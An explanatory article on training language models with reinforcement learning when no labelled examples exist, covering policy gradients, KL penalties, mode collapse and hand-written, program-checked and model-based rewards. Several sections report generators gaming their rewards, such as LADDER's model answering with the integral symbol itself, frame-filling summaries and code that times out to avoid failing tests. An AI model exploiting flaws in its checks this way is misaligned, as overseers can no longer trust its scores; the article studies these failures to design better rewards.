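# Training language models with learned or hand-designed rewards when labelled data is unavailable

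## Training a text generator when there are no examples to copy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions, without giving it examples to copy. A language model writes a text, a separate procedure computes a score for it, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's probabilities so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Sometimes a person writes the rule for computing the reward, and sometimes a second model learns it from data. Developers use reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, to make models better at mathematics and code, and to automate red-teaming, in which one model learns to write inputs that make another misbehave.

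Reinforcement learning matters most when a task has no correct outputs for supervised learning to learn from, but a finished text can still be scored. In March 2022, *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) described deep reinforcement learning for language as "still in its infancy" compared with supervised learning. By September 2025, there was enough research for *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to survey its use at every stage of a large model's development.

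### How a language model writes, and what imitation needs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

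π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · π(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. We write π for that distribution and call the model being trained the "generator".

The standard training method, maximum likelihood, takes a text that somebody has already written and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the text's tokens, where π is the probability the model assigns. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as matching, because the loss is smallest when the model's distribution equals the distribution of the examples.

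For a specific task, maximum likelihood needs labelled data, meaning inputs paired with correct or approved outputs, and it can require a lot of it. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained a headline generator using 179,414 pairs of an article's first sentence and its published headline. Without the headlines, the method could not be used, because there would be no text whose probability it should raise.

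Many text-generation tasks have no examples to copy. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes two such tasks: writing adversarial inputs that expose another model's errors, and finding prompts that steer a large model toward a wanted kind of output. A tester who already had many inputs that break a new model would have little need for a generator, and nobody knows in advance which wording of a prompt will steer best. Summarising is a more ordinary case, where an organisation may have a million documents but no summaries of them.

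Some things usually remain available, though.

- Unlabelled text. Ordinary writing contains no answers to the task, but a model that has learned to predict it already writes fluently.
- A classifier that somebody built for another purpose. A filter for offensive comments returns a probability that a text is offensive, and training can reward a low value, or a high one if the aim is to find failures.
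- A checking program. Liu and colleagues give unit tests for code and automatic verification of proofs as examples.
- Another language model, which can grade texts, or which may itself be the thing under test, so that its reply to a generated input determines the score.

Unlabelled text mostly provides a good starting point for training. The other three sources can be used to score a finished text, and reinforcement learning can train a model using only that score.

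### States, actions and a reward at the end

The terms of reinforcement learning apply fairly directly to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model computes these probabilities, so "policy" and "generator" mean the same thing here. The reward is r(y) after the last token and zero at every earlier step.

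Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over texts the generator might write:

J(π) = E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) · r(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, which runs over every possible text, but sampling gives an estimate. There is a second obstacle. A unit test passes or fails, and a pass/fail result has no slope for training to follow. Policy-gradient methods get round it by leaving the reward function alone and changing how often the generator writes each text. The basic update follows this direction in the space of model parameters:

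∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The method samples some texts, scores each one, and compares its score with a reference level b, called the baseline. It makes every token choice in a text somewhat more likely if the text scored above the baseline, and less likely if it scored below. The further the score is from the baseline, the larger the adjustment.

The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict it, while recent "group-relative" methods average the scores of several texts written for the same prompt. Suppose every text scores between 8 and 9. Without a baseline, training would raise the probability of every text it sampled, good or bad, and the differences between them would matter only after averaging over many samples. With b = 8.5, training immediately lowers the probability of texts that score below 8.5.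 Subtracting b reduces noise without biasing the result. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over the generator's own samples is exactly zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it at zero.

The weak point of the scheme is the single reward at the end. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of roughly 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which allows at least 10⁴⁰ different sequences. Starting from random parameters, they never got the plain algorithm to converge in reasonable time. Six years later Guo and colleagues gave the same diagnosis: almost everything an untrained generator writes is gibberish with zero reward. If all the samples score the same, r(y) − b is zero for each of them and the generator learns nothing. (Their own remedy was soft Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next token.)

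A generator that has already learned to predict unlabelled text is more likely to produce something that earns a reward than one that starts out random. Ranzato and colleagues compared the two by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. On one of their datasets, it was about 50 for a trained model and would be near 10,000 for a random one. The trained generator hasn't learned the task yet, but it can write sentences, and a few of them may earn some reward.

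### The KL penalty

If a generator is trained only to maximise expected reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed this out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and it is true even if the reward is perfect and the search exhaustive. They also listed studies from 2017 to 2021, in translation, dialogue, story writing and code, where training on reward had made the output less fluent and less varied. Collapse is the narrowing of a generator's output to a few near-identical texts, or to degenerate text.

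The common remedy keeps a frozen copy of the generator from before training, the reference model π_ref, and charges the generator for moving away from it:

J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Both averages are over texts that the generator writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β scales the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely as before, the penalty is β · ln 10, or about 2.3β, each time the generator writes it.

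This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J_β(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The inner denominator gives every text a positive weight: its reference probability times an exponential bonus for reward. These weights don't sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z:

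π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J_β(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π*. So the unique optimum is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the best achievable score is β · log Z.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics, with β as the temperature. Training only approaches π*, because Z is a sum over all texts and a neural network may not be able to represent the optimum exactly.

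To see what β does, suppose the generator can produce only three texts, A, B and C. The reference model gives A a much higher probability than B or C, but A has a reward of 0, while B and C each have a reward of 1.

| Text | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

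At β = 1, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27. Dividing each by their total, about 1.52, gives the probabilities in the column. At β = 0.2, the bonus factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 instead of e ≈ 2.7, so A's probability falls to nearly zero.

Collapsing to always writing B is suboptimal in both cases. At β = 1 it scores 1 − ln 5 ≈ −0.61, below both the untouched reference model's 0.30 and the optimum's 0.42. At β = 0.2 it scores 0.68, against the optimum's 0.76. The gap keeps shrinking as β falls, and at β = 0.001 the optimum beats "always B" by only 0.0004.

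### Why generators collapse anyway

In the table, B stays exactly twice as likely as C for any β. Dividing π*(B) by π*(C) cancels Z and, since the rewards are equal, the exponentials too, leaving only the reference ratio of 2:1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if a good text starts out rarer than an equally good one, it remains rarer by the same ratio at the optimum, and lowering β doesn't help.

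*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could write. That guarantee is weak when rewards differ. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two texts with equal reference probability and rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better text becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. Among good texts with equal rewards, though, the optimum preserves the reference model's variety.

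Real training often departs from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. Some seem to have settled on 2, which the optimum excludes at any β, so something in the training process must be changing the ratio between the two answers.

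One possible explanation is chance in sampling. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, point out that a correct text earns reward only if the generator writes it. In the toy case, a batch of eight texts from the reference model lacks C 43% of the time and B only 17% of the time. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", by which likelier texts gain more probability. This can't explain a change in the ratio of B to C, because the gain is proportional to the starting probability and so both grow by the same factor.

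Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the gradient. A generator converts raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of expected reward with respect to a text's score includes that text's probability as a factor. In the toy case, B and C both earn 0.7 more than the average reward of 0.3, but B's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and C's at only 0.07. With no KL penalty, the ratio of B to C grows from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time A has fallen to 1%. Sinha and colleagues call the end state inevitable and the growth exponential. "Exponential" is too strong when the rewards are exactly equal, because the advantage of B and C over the average shrinks as A disappears, which slows the drift. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back, but only weakly when β is small.

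Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update, which raises expected reward while penalizing distance from the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded texts by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. They attribute the collapse in variety to accumulated noise. Each real update relies on a finite sample, so it misses the ideal by a random amount, and the next update starts from the shifted distribution. The errors average out to zero but still reduce variety, much as chance alone can eliminate a gene variant from a small population. Under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, they prove that the spread of the output falls on average, even when every text gets the same reward.

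These mechanisms can operate together, and no experiment here separates their contributions in a large model. Adding a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy on mathematics problems drop abruptly late in training, in two model families and under five training recipes, one of which included the penalty. They attribute the drop to the generator concentrating on a single solution strategy. They also prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough, relative to the penalty's weight β, the optimal policy under the penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

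## Writing a reward by hand

Everything so far has taken the reward r(y) as given. When a task has no approved outputs to compare against, somebody has to decide what r(y) measures, and the most direct way is to write it as a formula or a program. The procedure goes like this:

1. State in ordinary words what a good output does.
2. For each part of that statement, find something a computer can measure.
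3. For each measure, ask what worthless text would score well on it.
4. Add a term that gives that text a low score, then go back to step 3.

Handwritten rewards usually have several terms because each term penalises worthless text that another would reward. In summarisation, for example, if the reward measures only shortness, the best summary is an empty one. If it measures only how many of the article's keywords appear, the best summary is a list of keywords. If it measures only how probable the text is under a language model, a bland, generic sentence will score well.

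### The Summary Loop

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to summarise news articles without example summaries. They defined a summary as a brief, fluent text that covers the main points of a document. Brevity was easy to enforce by stopping generation at a word limit.

Coverage is measured with a fill-in-the-blanks test. A program picks the 15 words most distinctive of an article and blanks out every occurrence. A second model, BERT, reads the summary next to the blanked article and guesses the missing words. The coverage score is the share of blanks it gets right, minus the share it gets right with no summary. Without the subtraction, the generator would get credit for the blanks that BERT can fill from the rest of the article, about a third of the total. BERT was trained for this task with the first 50 words of each article in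 place of a summary.

The fluency term is a language model's log-probability for the summary, rescaled to run from roughly 0 to 1. The whole reward is:

R = 5 · coverage + fluency − 2 · (number of guardrails triggered)

A guardrail is a yes/no check for one particular kind of bad text. Laban and colleagues used three:

- Repetition. The penalty applies if any three-word sequence occurs twice.
- Unfinished sentences. The generator tended to write up to the word limit and stop mid-sentence, so a summary without an end marker gets the penalty.
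- Frame filling. In one case the generator learned to write every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z". Dropping names and keywords into the slots earned a little coverage, and the result was often false. The check looks at the last 100 summaries and applies the penalty if any word turns up in the same position in more than half of them.

Human-written summaries score 0.392 for coverage and 0.612 for fluency, or about 2.6 in total. Triggering one guardrail therefore removes most of the score a good summary would get. Between 2% and 5% of the finished models' summaries triggered each guardrail.

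The usual test for summaries is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. On a standard set of news articles, the Summary Loop scored 37.7. Two versions of the Pointer-Generator, a 2017 system trained on human summaries, scored 36.4 and 39.5, and the much stronger PEGASUS scored 44.1. Copying the first three sentences of each article scores 40.3, higher than every system here except PEGASUS.

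One of the researchers read 200 summaries without knowing which system had written them, and found factual errors in 24% of the Summary Loop's. The better Pointer-Generator had errors in only 11%, though it mostly copied from the article. The Summary Loop's reward doesn't measure whether a summary is true. For example, one article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favour, and the summary used the right keywords but said couples were opting for them.

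The trained generator's summaries also scored higher than the human ones on coverage and fluency. This is weak evidence of quality, because the generator was trained to raise those two scores.

### Keep It Simple

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, used the same approach to rewrite news paragraphs in easier English. A good rewrite is simpler than the original, fluent, and tells the reader the same things, a property they call salience. This time they multiplied the terms, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

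R = simplicity × fluency × salience × guardrails

The simplicity score is itself the product of two scores. One uses the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates from sentence and word length the school grade a reader needs. The other compares how common the added words are with how common the deleted words were. On its scale of 0 to 8, "vigorous" scores 3.54 and "strong" 5.23. Both scores have targets taken from human simplifications. A paragraph at grade 10 should drop by about three grades, and the new words should be 0.4 points more common on average. Because of these targets, the generator isn't rewarded for cutting everything into three-word sentences.

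For fluency they again used a language model's probability, but a generator can learn to exploit the flaws of a fixed language model, for example by changing capitalisation. So they added a classifier that tells real paragraphs from generated ones, and retrained it after every 2,000 samples. In the Summary Loop they had frozen all the scoring models because they feared that models trained together would learn to cheat together. That concern doesn't apply to the classifier in the same way, because it is trained against the generator.

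The fill-in-the-blanks test measures salience, with about 40% of the words blanked because a simplification should keep nearly everything. The guardrails set the whole reward to zero if the rewrite is shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original, or if it names a person, place or organisation that the original doesn't. The check on names is crude because it rules out replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia", which a human editor might do.

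The system still used some labelled data. The targets and cut-offs came from 40,000 pairs of original and simplified paragraphs, although the generator never trained on example rewrites.

Laban and colleagues then retrained the generator with each term removed. In the table, SARI and BLEU compare a rewrite with a human one, and Lexile is a readability measure that was not part of the reward.

| Terms in the reward | SARI | BLEU | Rewrites easier by Lexile | Coverage |
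|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.64 |
| No fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.90 |
| No salience | 0.695 | 0.591 | 65% | 0.70 |
| No simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 23% | 0.81 |

Without the fluency term, the generator wrote strings of fragments such as "The of.. To mark." but still beat the full system in every column of the results table. Anyone judging by the scores alone would have deleted the term. The case for the salience term also rests more on reading the outputs than on the scores. Average coverage was higher without the salience term than with it, but in one example the generator without it left out that a rover was on Mars.

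The SARI comparison with supervised systems is hard to interpret because a generator that writes fragments scores 0.718, higher than both Keep It Simple (0.709) and the best supervised system, ACCESS (0.674). A reading test is better evidence. Crowdworkers had to answer questions about a text until they got them all right, which took 174 seconds on average with the original, 189 with ACCESS's version and 143 with Keep It Simple's. Some of that gain came from shorter texts. After adjusting for length, readers were about 6% faster than expected with Keep It Simple and 15% faster with the human simplifications.

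### Sums, products, thresholds and constraints

The Summary Loop adds its terms and Keep It Simple multiplies them. The choice can reverse which text wins. Suppose two texts have three scores each:

| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Sum, but zero if any score is below 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 |

In a sum, two high scores can pay for a terrible one. In a product they can't, which is why Laban and colleagues switched.

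With a product, improving one factor barely raises the reward when another is near zero. Suppose a text has a fluency of 0.01 and scores 0.5 on the other two factors, for a reward of 0.0025. Raising its simplicity to 0.9 adds only 0.002, where a sum would add 0.4. If fluency is exactly zero, raising simplicity adds nothing, and if every sampled text has a zero on some factor, all the rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing. Many current algorithms divide rewards by their spread within a group of samples, which enlarges small differences but can't help when the rewards are all equal. It also enlarges noise. If fluency drifts from 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, the original reward rises by 0.0025, more than the 0.002 gained by improving simplicity.

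Rescaling helps by making each measure vary across the texts that the generator actually writes. In Keep It Simple, the language-model score is 1 if the rewrite is at least as probable per word as the original, and falls linearly to 0 as its average log-probability drops to 1.3 below the original's. The paper uses 1.3 because human simplifications then average 0.9. A much smaller value would have given zero to many decent rewrites. Another option is to replace a factor x with 0.1 + 0.9x, which keeps it above zero but gives bad texts a small reward.

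The terms in a summed reward need rescaling because a term that varies between 0 and 10 will dominate one that varies between 0 and 1, even if both have a weight of 1. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (a 2025 paper on summaries without reference texts) divides each term by its standard deviation, then doubles the weight of the term its designers care about most. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions from documents in another language, keeps all three terms between 0 and 1 and starts with equal weights. It then halves the weight for answering in the right language, to stop that term from dominating early training.

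GDPO normalises each reward separately within a group of samples. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, explain that this keeps different combinations of rewards distinct. Suppose one text has the right answer in the wrong format, two have the wrong answer in the right format, and a fourth has neither. If each success scores 1, the first three texts tie. Rescaling each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before adding them gives totals of 0.73, 0.42, 0.42 and −1.58. The text with the right answer now scores highest because right answers were rarer in the group than right formats.

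Normalising reward terms doesn't correct for overlap between them. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that if two terms tend to rise together, a sum counts what they share twice. They remove the correlation before adding the terms, but this can backfire. In a mathematics test with two nearly identical rewards, it pushed down the one with the smaller weight.

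Giving one component of a reward more weight does not reliably improve the quality it targets. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several reward weightings for training language models to generate process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. With a Llama model, three weighted rewards did worse than the baseline reward on every dimension of quality, including the ones they were meant to improve, and in one case the output collapsed into process models that mostly broke the rules. A Qwen model responded somewhat better, but always with side effects.

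Some requirements shouldn't be up for trade at all. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes training a search agent on a weighted sum of several terms and watching the reward rise while accuracy fell. The fix was a gate: the other terms pay out only when the answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two further options. A lexicographic reward looks at a lower-priority term only to break ties on a higher one. A constrained reward raises one term while keeping another above a floor c, typically by training on

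r₁ + λ · (r₂ − c)

and adjusting λ along the way. While the average of r₂ is below c, λ goes up, and once r₂ is comfortably above c, λ comes down. The designer picks a floor instead of a weight, which is often easier to justify. A floor on the average still lets some individual texts fall below it, though, and a threshold on each text doesn't.

Products and gates don't always beat sums. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried four ways of combining a main reward with bonuses for things like complexity and variety, and found the plain sum the most stable, possibly because it varied less. I think this is because the bonuses rewarded optional qualities. A puzzle doesn't have to be especially varied, whereas a summary has to be fluent to be useful.

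### Rewards computed by a program

Keyword coverage and reading grade are proxies for quality. For some tasks, a program can check correctness directly, by running code against tests, checking an integral numerically, or checking that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules.

This is useful because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a solver has to think of the right technique to integrate x · cos x, but a program can check the candidate x · sin x + cos x by estimating the area under x · cos x over a short interval. From 1 to 1.1, that area is about 0.052. The candidate should grow by the same amount over that interval, and it does. If the solver had forgotten the "+ cos x", its answer would have grown by 0.139, and the program would have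 rejected it.

Some program-checked rewards still need labelled data. Grading a mathematics problem by matching the final answer requires the correct answer, and grading code requires tests, which somebody usually has to write. The integral check needs only the question, and a proof checker needs only the statement to be proved, although somebody still has to state it correctly.

### LADDER

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) used the integral check to train small models. Its program picks five random points between −10 and 10, compares the two quantities over an interval of length 0.1 around each, and accepts the answer if they agree to within 1%.

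Even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that never gets an answer right. Researchers deliberately chose problems that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters couldn't solve. When they trained it directly on ten of these, accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. So they had a model write easier versions of each problem, then easier versions of those, about 500 per original. The Llama model could solve some of these and earn a reward, and it progressed from there to harder ones. Its accuracy on 100 test problems rose from 1% to 82%. About 8% of the new problems were effectively unsolvable, but they did little harm beyond wasting computing time, because nobody had to supply answers and attempts at these problems earned no reward.

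The generator also learned to exploit a flaw in the checker by answering with the integration symbol itself, stating only that the integral of f is the integral of f. This is true, so a numerical comparison accepts it. Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters for such answers, which is another instance of step 4 of the procedure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns of a similar trick with code, where a model may write programs that time out instead of failing their tests.

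With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on the 2025 qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee from 50% to 73%. For each question the model still got wrong, the researchers then generated about 800 related problems and trained the model on them for 100 steps. This raised the score to 90%, above the 80% of OpenAI's o1. They counted a question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point, and acknowledge that this is a much more generous test than o1's single attempt without a checker. More attempts alone don't explain the gain, because 100 attempts per question without the extra training did worse.

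### Absolute Zero

LADDER started from a few human-chosen problems. In Absolute Zero, one model both invents the problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden:

- Given the program and input, predict the output.
- Given the program and output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts.
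- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program. The interpreter tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen.

The second task shows most clearly that checking can be easier than solving, since running a program forwards is much easier than working backwards from its result. In the first task, the interpreter can produce the answer as easily as it can check one, but the task is still hard for the model because it has to work out the output without running any code.

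Before a problem enters training, the interpreter confirms that the program runs, avoids certain risky modules and gives the same output twice. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a broken format. The reward for inventing a problem depends on how often the solver succeeds at it:

r = 1 − (success rate), or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

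A problem that the solver gets right once in eight tries gets a reward of 0.875, and an impossible one gets zero. Rewarding problems that the model can only just solve addresses the same difficulty as LADDER's easier variants.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way without any outside problems. Its average across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, ahead of the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. That lead depends on averaging the two subjects. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, a striking gain given that it trained only on code, but a model trained on 484,000 human-curated examples reached 45.8. Rewarding the model for inventing good problems made only a small difference in a test on a related model, where training only the solver lowered the score by 1.4 points.

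Not every attempt to make the problems harder worked. When the researchers asked for new programs built on top of earlier ones, the model often wrote a program that just called the earlier one and returned its result, which met the request but made the problem no harder.

### Where there is no checker

Program-checked rewards are now central to training models for reasoning. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) credit these rewards with much of the recent progress of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, although that training relied on known answers. For training without known answers, they found early evidence that rewards based on answers being easier to check than to find can keep improving a model, whereas rewards based on the model's own confidence eventually make it worse.

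A hand-written reward works only for tasks whose outputs a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as areas with no deterministic check, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context, taste or long-term effects. Summaries and simplified news articles have the same problem. A program can count the keywords in a summary of wedding statistics, but checking whether the summary has mixed up the figures requires understanding the text.

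## Getting a reward from classifiers, AI judges and unlabelled text

A trained model can judge some aspects of a text that a program can't, and its output can serve as the reward. This reward is only as good as the standards the model has learned, which usually came from people. Yang and colleagues rank reward sources by how often a person has to intervene. At the lowest level, a person supplies an answer or a judgement for every training example. At the next, people put their standards into a reusable evaluator, such as a classifier or a list of criteria, which can score any number of texts. At higher levels, the evidence comes from a stored text, from running a program or from the generator itself, though somebody still wrote the text or designed the program.

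### Classifiers built for another purpose

A classifier takes a text and returns the probability p that it belongs to some category. A style classifier might estimate whether a text is formal, and a toxicity classifier whether it is abusive. An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, so it could be used to penalise a summary that contradicts its article. Training can use p itself as the reward, or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can still rise a lot when p is already close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the first reward but 2.3 to the second.

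An existing classifier is attractive as a reward mainly because it is convenient. It is already built, it runs quickly, and its graded probability gives training more information than a pass or a fail. The reward reflects what the annotators who labelled the classifier's training examples considered abusive or formal, and they labelled those examples for some other purpose.

A classifier can become less reliable as a reward when the generator's texts differ from the classifier's training examples, even if only the proportions change. Suppose that 10% of online comments are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 91% of the comments it flags are abusive. Suppose a tester then uses the classifier to reward a generator for writing abuse, which it initially does in one text per thousand. With the same error rates, only about 8% of the flagged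 texts are abusive, so early training mostly reinforces the classifier's mistakes.

The error rates also rarely stay the same, because a classifier learns whatever features separated the categories in its training data, and those features may mean little elsewhere. An entailment classifier that relies on shared words will accept "the lawyer sued the judge" as following from "the judge sued the lawyer". A toxicity classifier can misclassify an insult quoted in a news report as abuse. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs, whose scores tend to depend on length and formatting. A quick precaution is to score a few hundred of the generator's own texts before training and read the highest-scoring ones.

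### Telling generated text from real text

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the generator's texts from real ones. The generator's reward is the discriminator's estimate of how likely a text is to be real, and the two models train in alternation. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are based on this idea.

On paper the scheme works perfectly. Let p(y) be the probability of a text in the real collection and π(y) its probability under the generator. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, its best possible estimate is

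D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

The log-odds of this estimate are log(p(y)/π(y)). Their average over the generator's texts is −KL(π‖p), which is highest when the generator's distribution π matches the real distribution p.

This reward depends on the generator, so it goes out of date as soon as the generator changes. Suppose the real collection contains two texts, B and C, in equal numbers, and the generator writes B 90% of the time. The discriminator gives B 0.36 and C 0.83, which correctly favours C. But while the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's best response is to write C every time. After retraining, the discriminator gives C 0.33 and would give B nearly 1. The generator then shifts back towards B if it still writes B occasionally; otherwise, it never receives the higher reward and stays on C.

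Small, frequent updates to both models reduce the swings, but the two also have to stay evenly matched. If the discriminator easily recognises every generated text, it scores them all near zero, and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) cites instability, particularly collapse, as a reason to avoid adversarial training. It adds that adversarial training needs paired data, since a discriminator can't otherwise learn which outputs suit which inputs.

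People choose the collection of real texts, and so decide what the generator should resemble. But an output can resemble real text without doing the task well, so a discriminator is most useful as one reward term among several, as in Keep It Simple. A newer approach trains the discriminator in advance, so that it doesn't have to compete with the generator during training. Yang and colleagues describe POLAR, which learns to recognise whether two outputs came from the same policy. Its developers then adjust it to criteria that people have set.

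### Recovering a reward from an ordinary language model

Hao and colleagues take their reward from a language model that has already had ordinary maximum-likelihood training. That training is also called teacher forcing, because the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding ones. Given the text so far, s, the model computes a raw score f(s, a) for each possible next token a, and turns the scores into probabilities:

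p(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′)

The derivation works backwards from behaviour to reward, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning.

1. Let q(s, a) be the total reward still to come if the writer adds a to s and then continues as well as possible. Assume that the people who wrote the examples chose each token with probability proportional to exp q(s, a). Without an assumption of this kind, many different rewards would explain the same examples.
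2. The model's probabilities have the same form. Adding a to s always produces the same new text, s + a, so the probability of a whole example is just the product of its token probabilities. Fitting q to the examples by maximum likelihood is therefore the same problem as ordinary training, and f can stand in for q.
3. By definition, q is the immediate reward plus the best total available afterwards: q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max q(s + a, a′), where the maximum is over the following token a′.
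4. Put f in place of q and rearrange:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − max f(s + a, a′)

Nothing follows the last token, so its reward is f(s, a). This method gives a reward for every token, whereas most of the methods so far give a single number at the end.

Adding up the rewards for a whole text cancels most of the terms. Apart from the first token's raw score, the total consists of a penalty at each step for the gap in log probability between the chosen token and the model's most probable token. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of 10% and the most probable one 40%, the penalty is ln 4, or about 1.4. A text that uses the most probable token at every step gets the highest total, so the reward contains no knowledge of the task that the original model lacked. Any improvement has to come from the extra training on new inputs and on continuing the generator's own sentences.

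Hao and colleagues trained T5-Base, a small language model, on 60,000 pairs of dialogue turns and replies, then used reinforcement learning on a million lines of film dialogue without their replies. This raised BLEU-2, which measures the overlap in words and word pairs with a human reply, from 8.96 to 11.02. Training the model further on its own replies instead gave only 9.10. A learned reward that predicted BLEU gave 10.34, even though BLEU was also the test metric. Much of the gain came from rewarding every token. When the researchers instead gave the same total reward at the end of each reply, the score was 9.75.

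On paraphrasing, a version of BLEU that penalises copying rose only from 23.27 to 23.78. Word overlap is also a poor measure of dialogue, where a good reply may share no words with the reference reply. The method suits tasks with some labelled pairs and many more unlabelled inputs, and the people who wrote the pairs set the standard for good output. Without any pairs, it can only reward text to which a general language model already assigns high probability.

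### Language models applying written criteria

A language model can also grade a text against plain-language instructions. In an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), people wrote a list of principles and a language model used them to pick the less harmful of two replies. Researchers then trained a reward model on its choices. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI broke the behaviour they wanted into yes/no statements, such as "the refusal contains an apology". A language model checked each statement, and a weighted sum of the results formed part of the reward. They called these "rule-based rewards", a term that mathematics papers also use for programs that compare answers.

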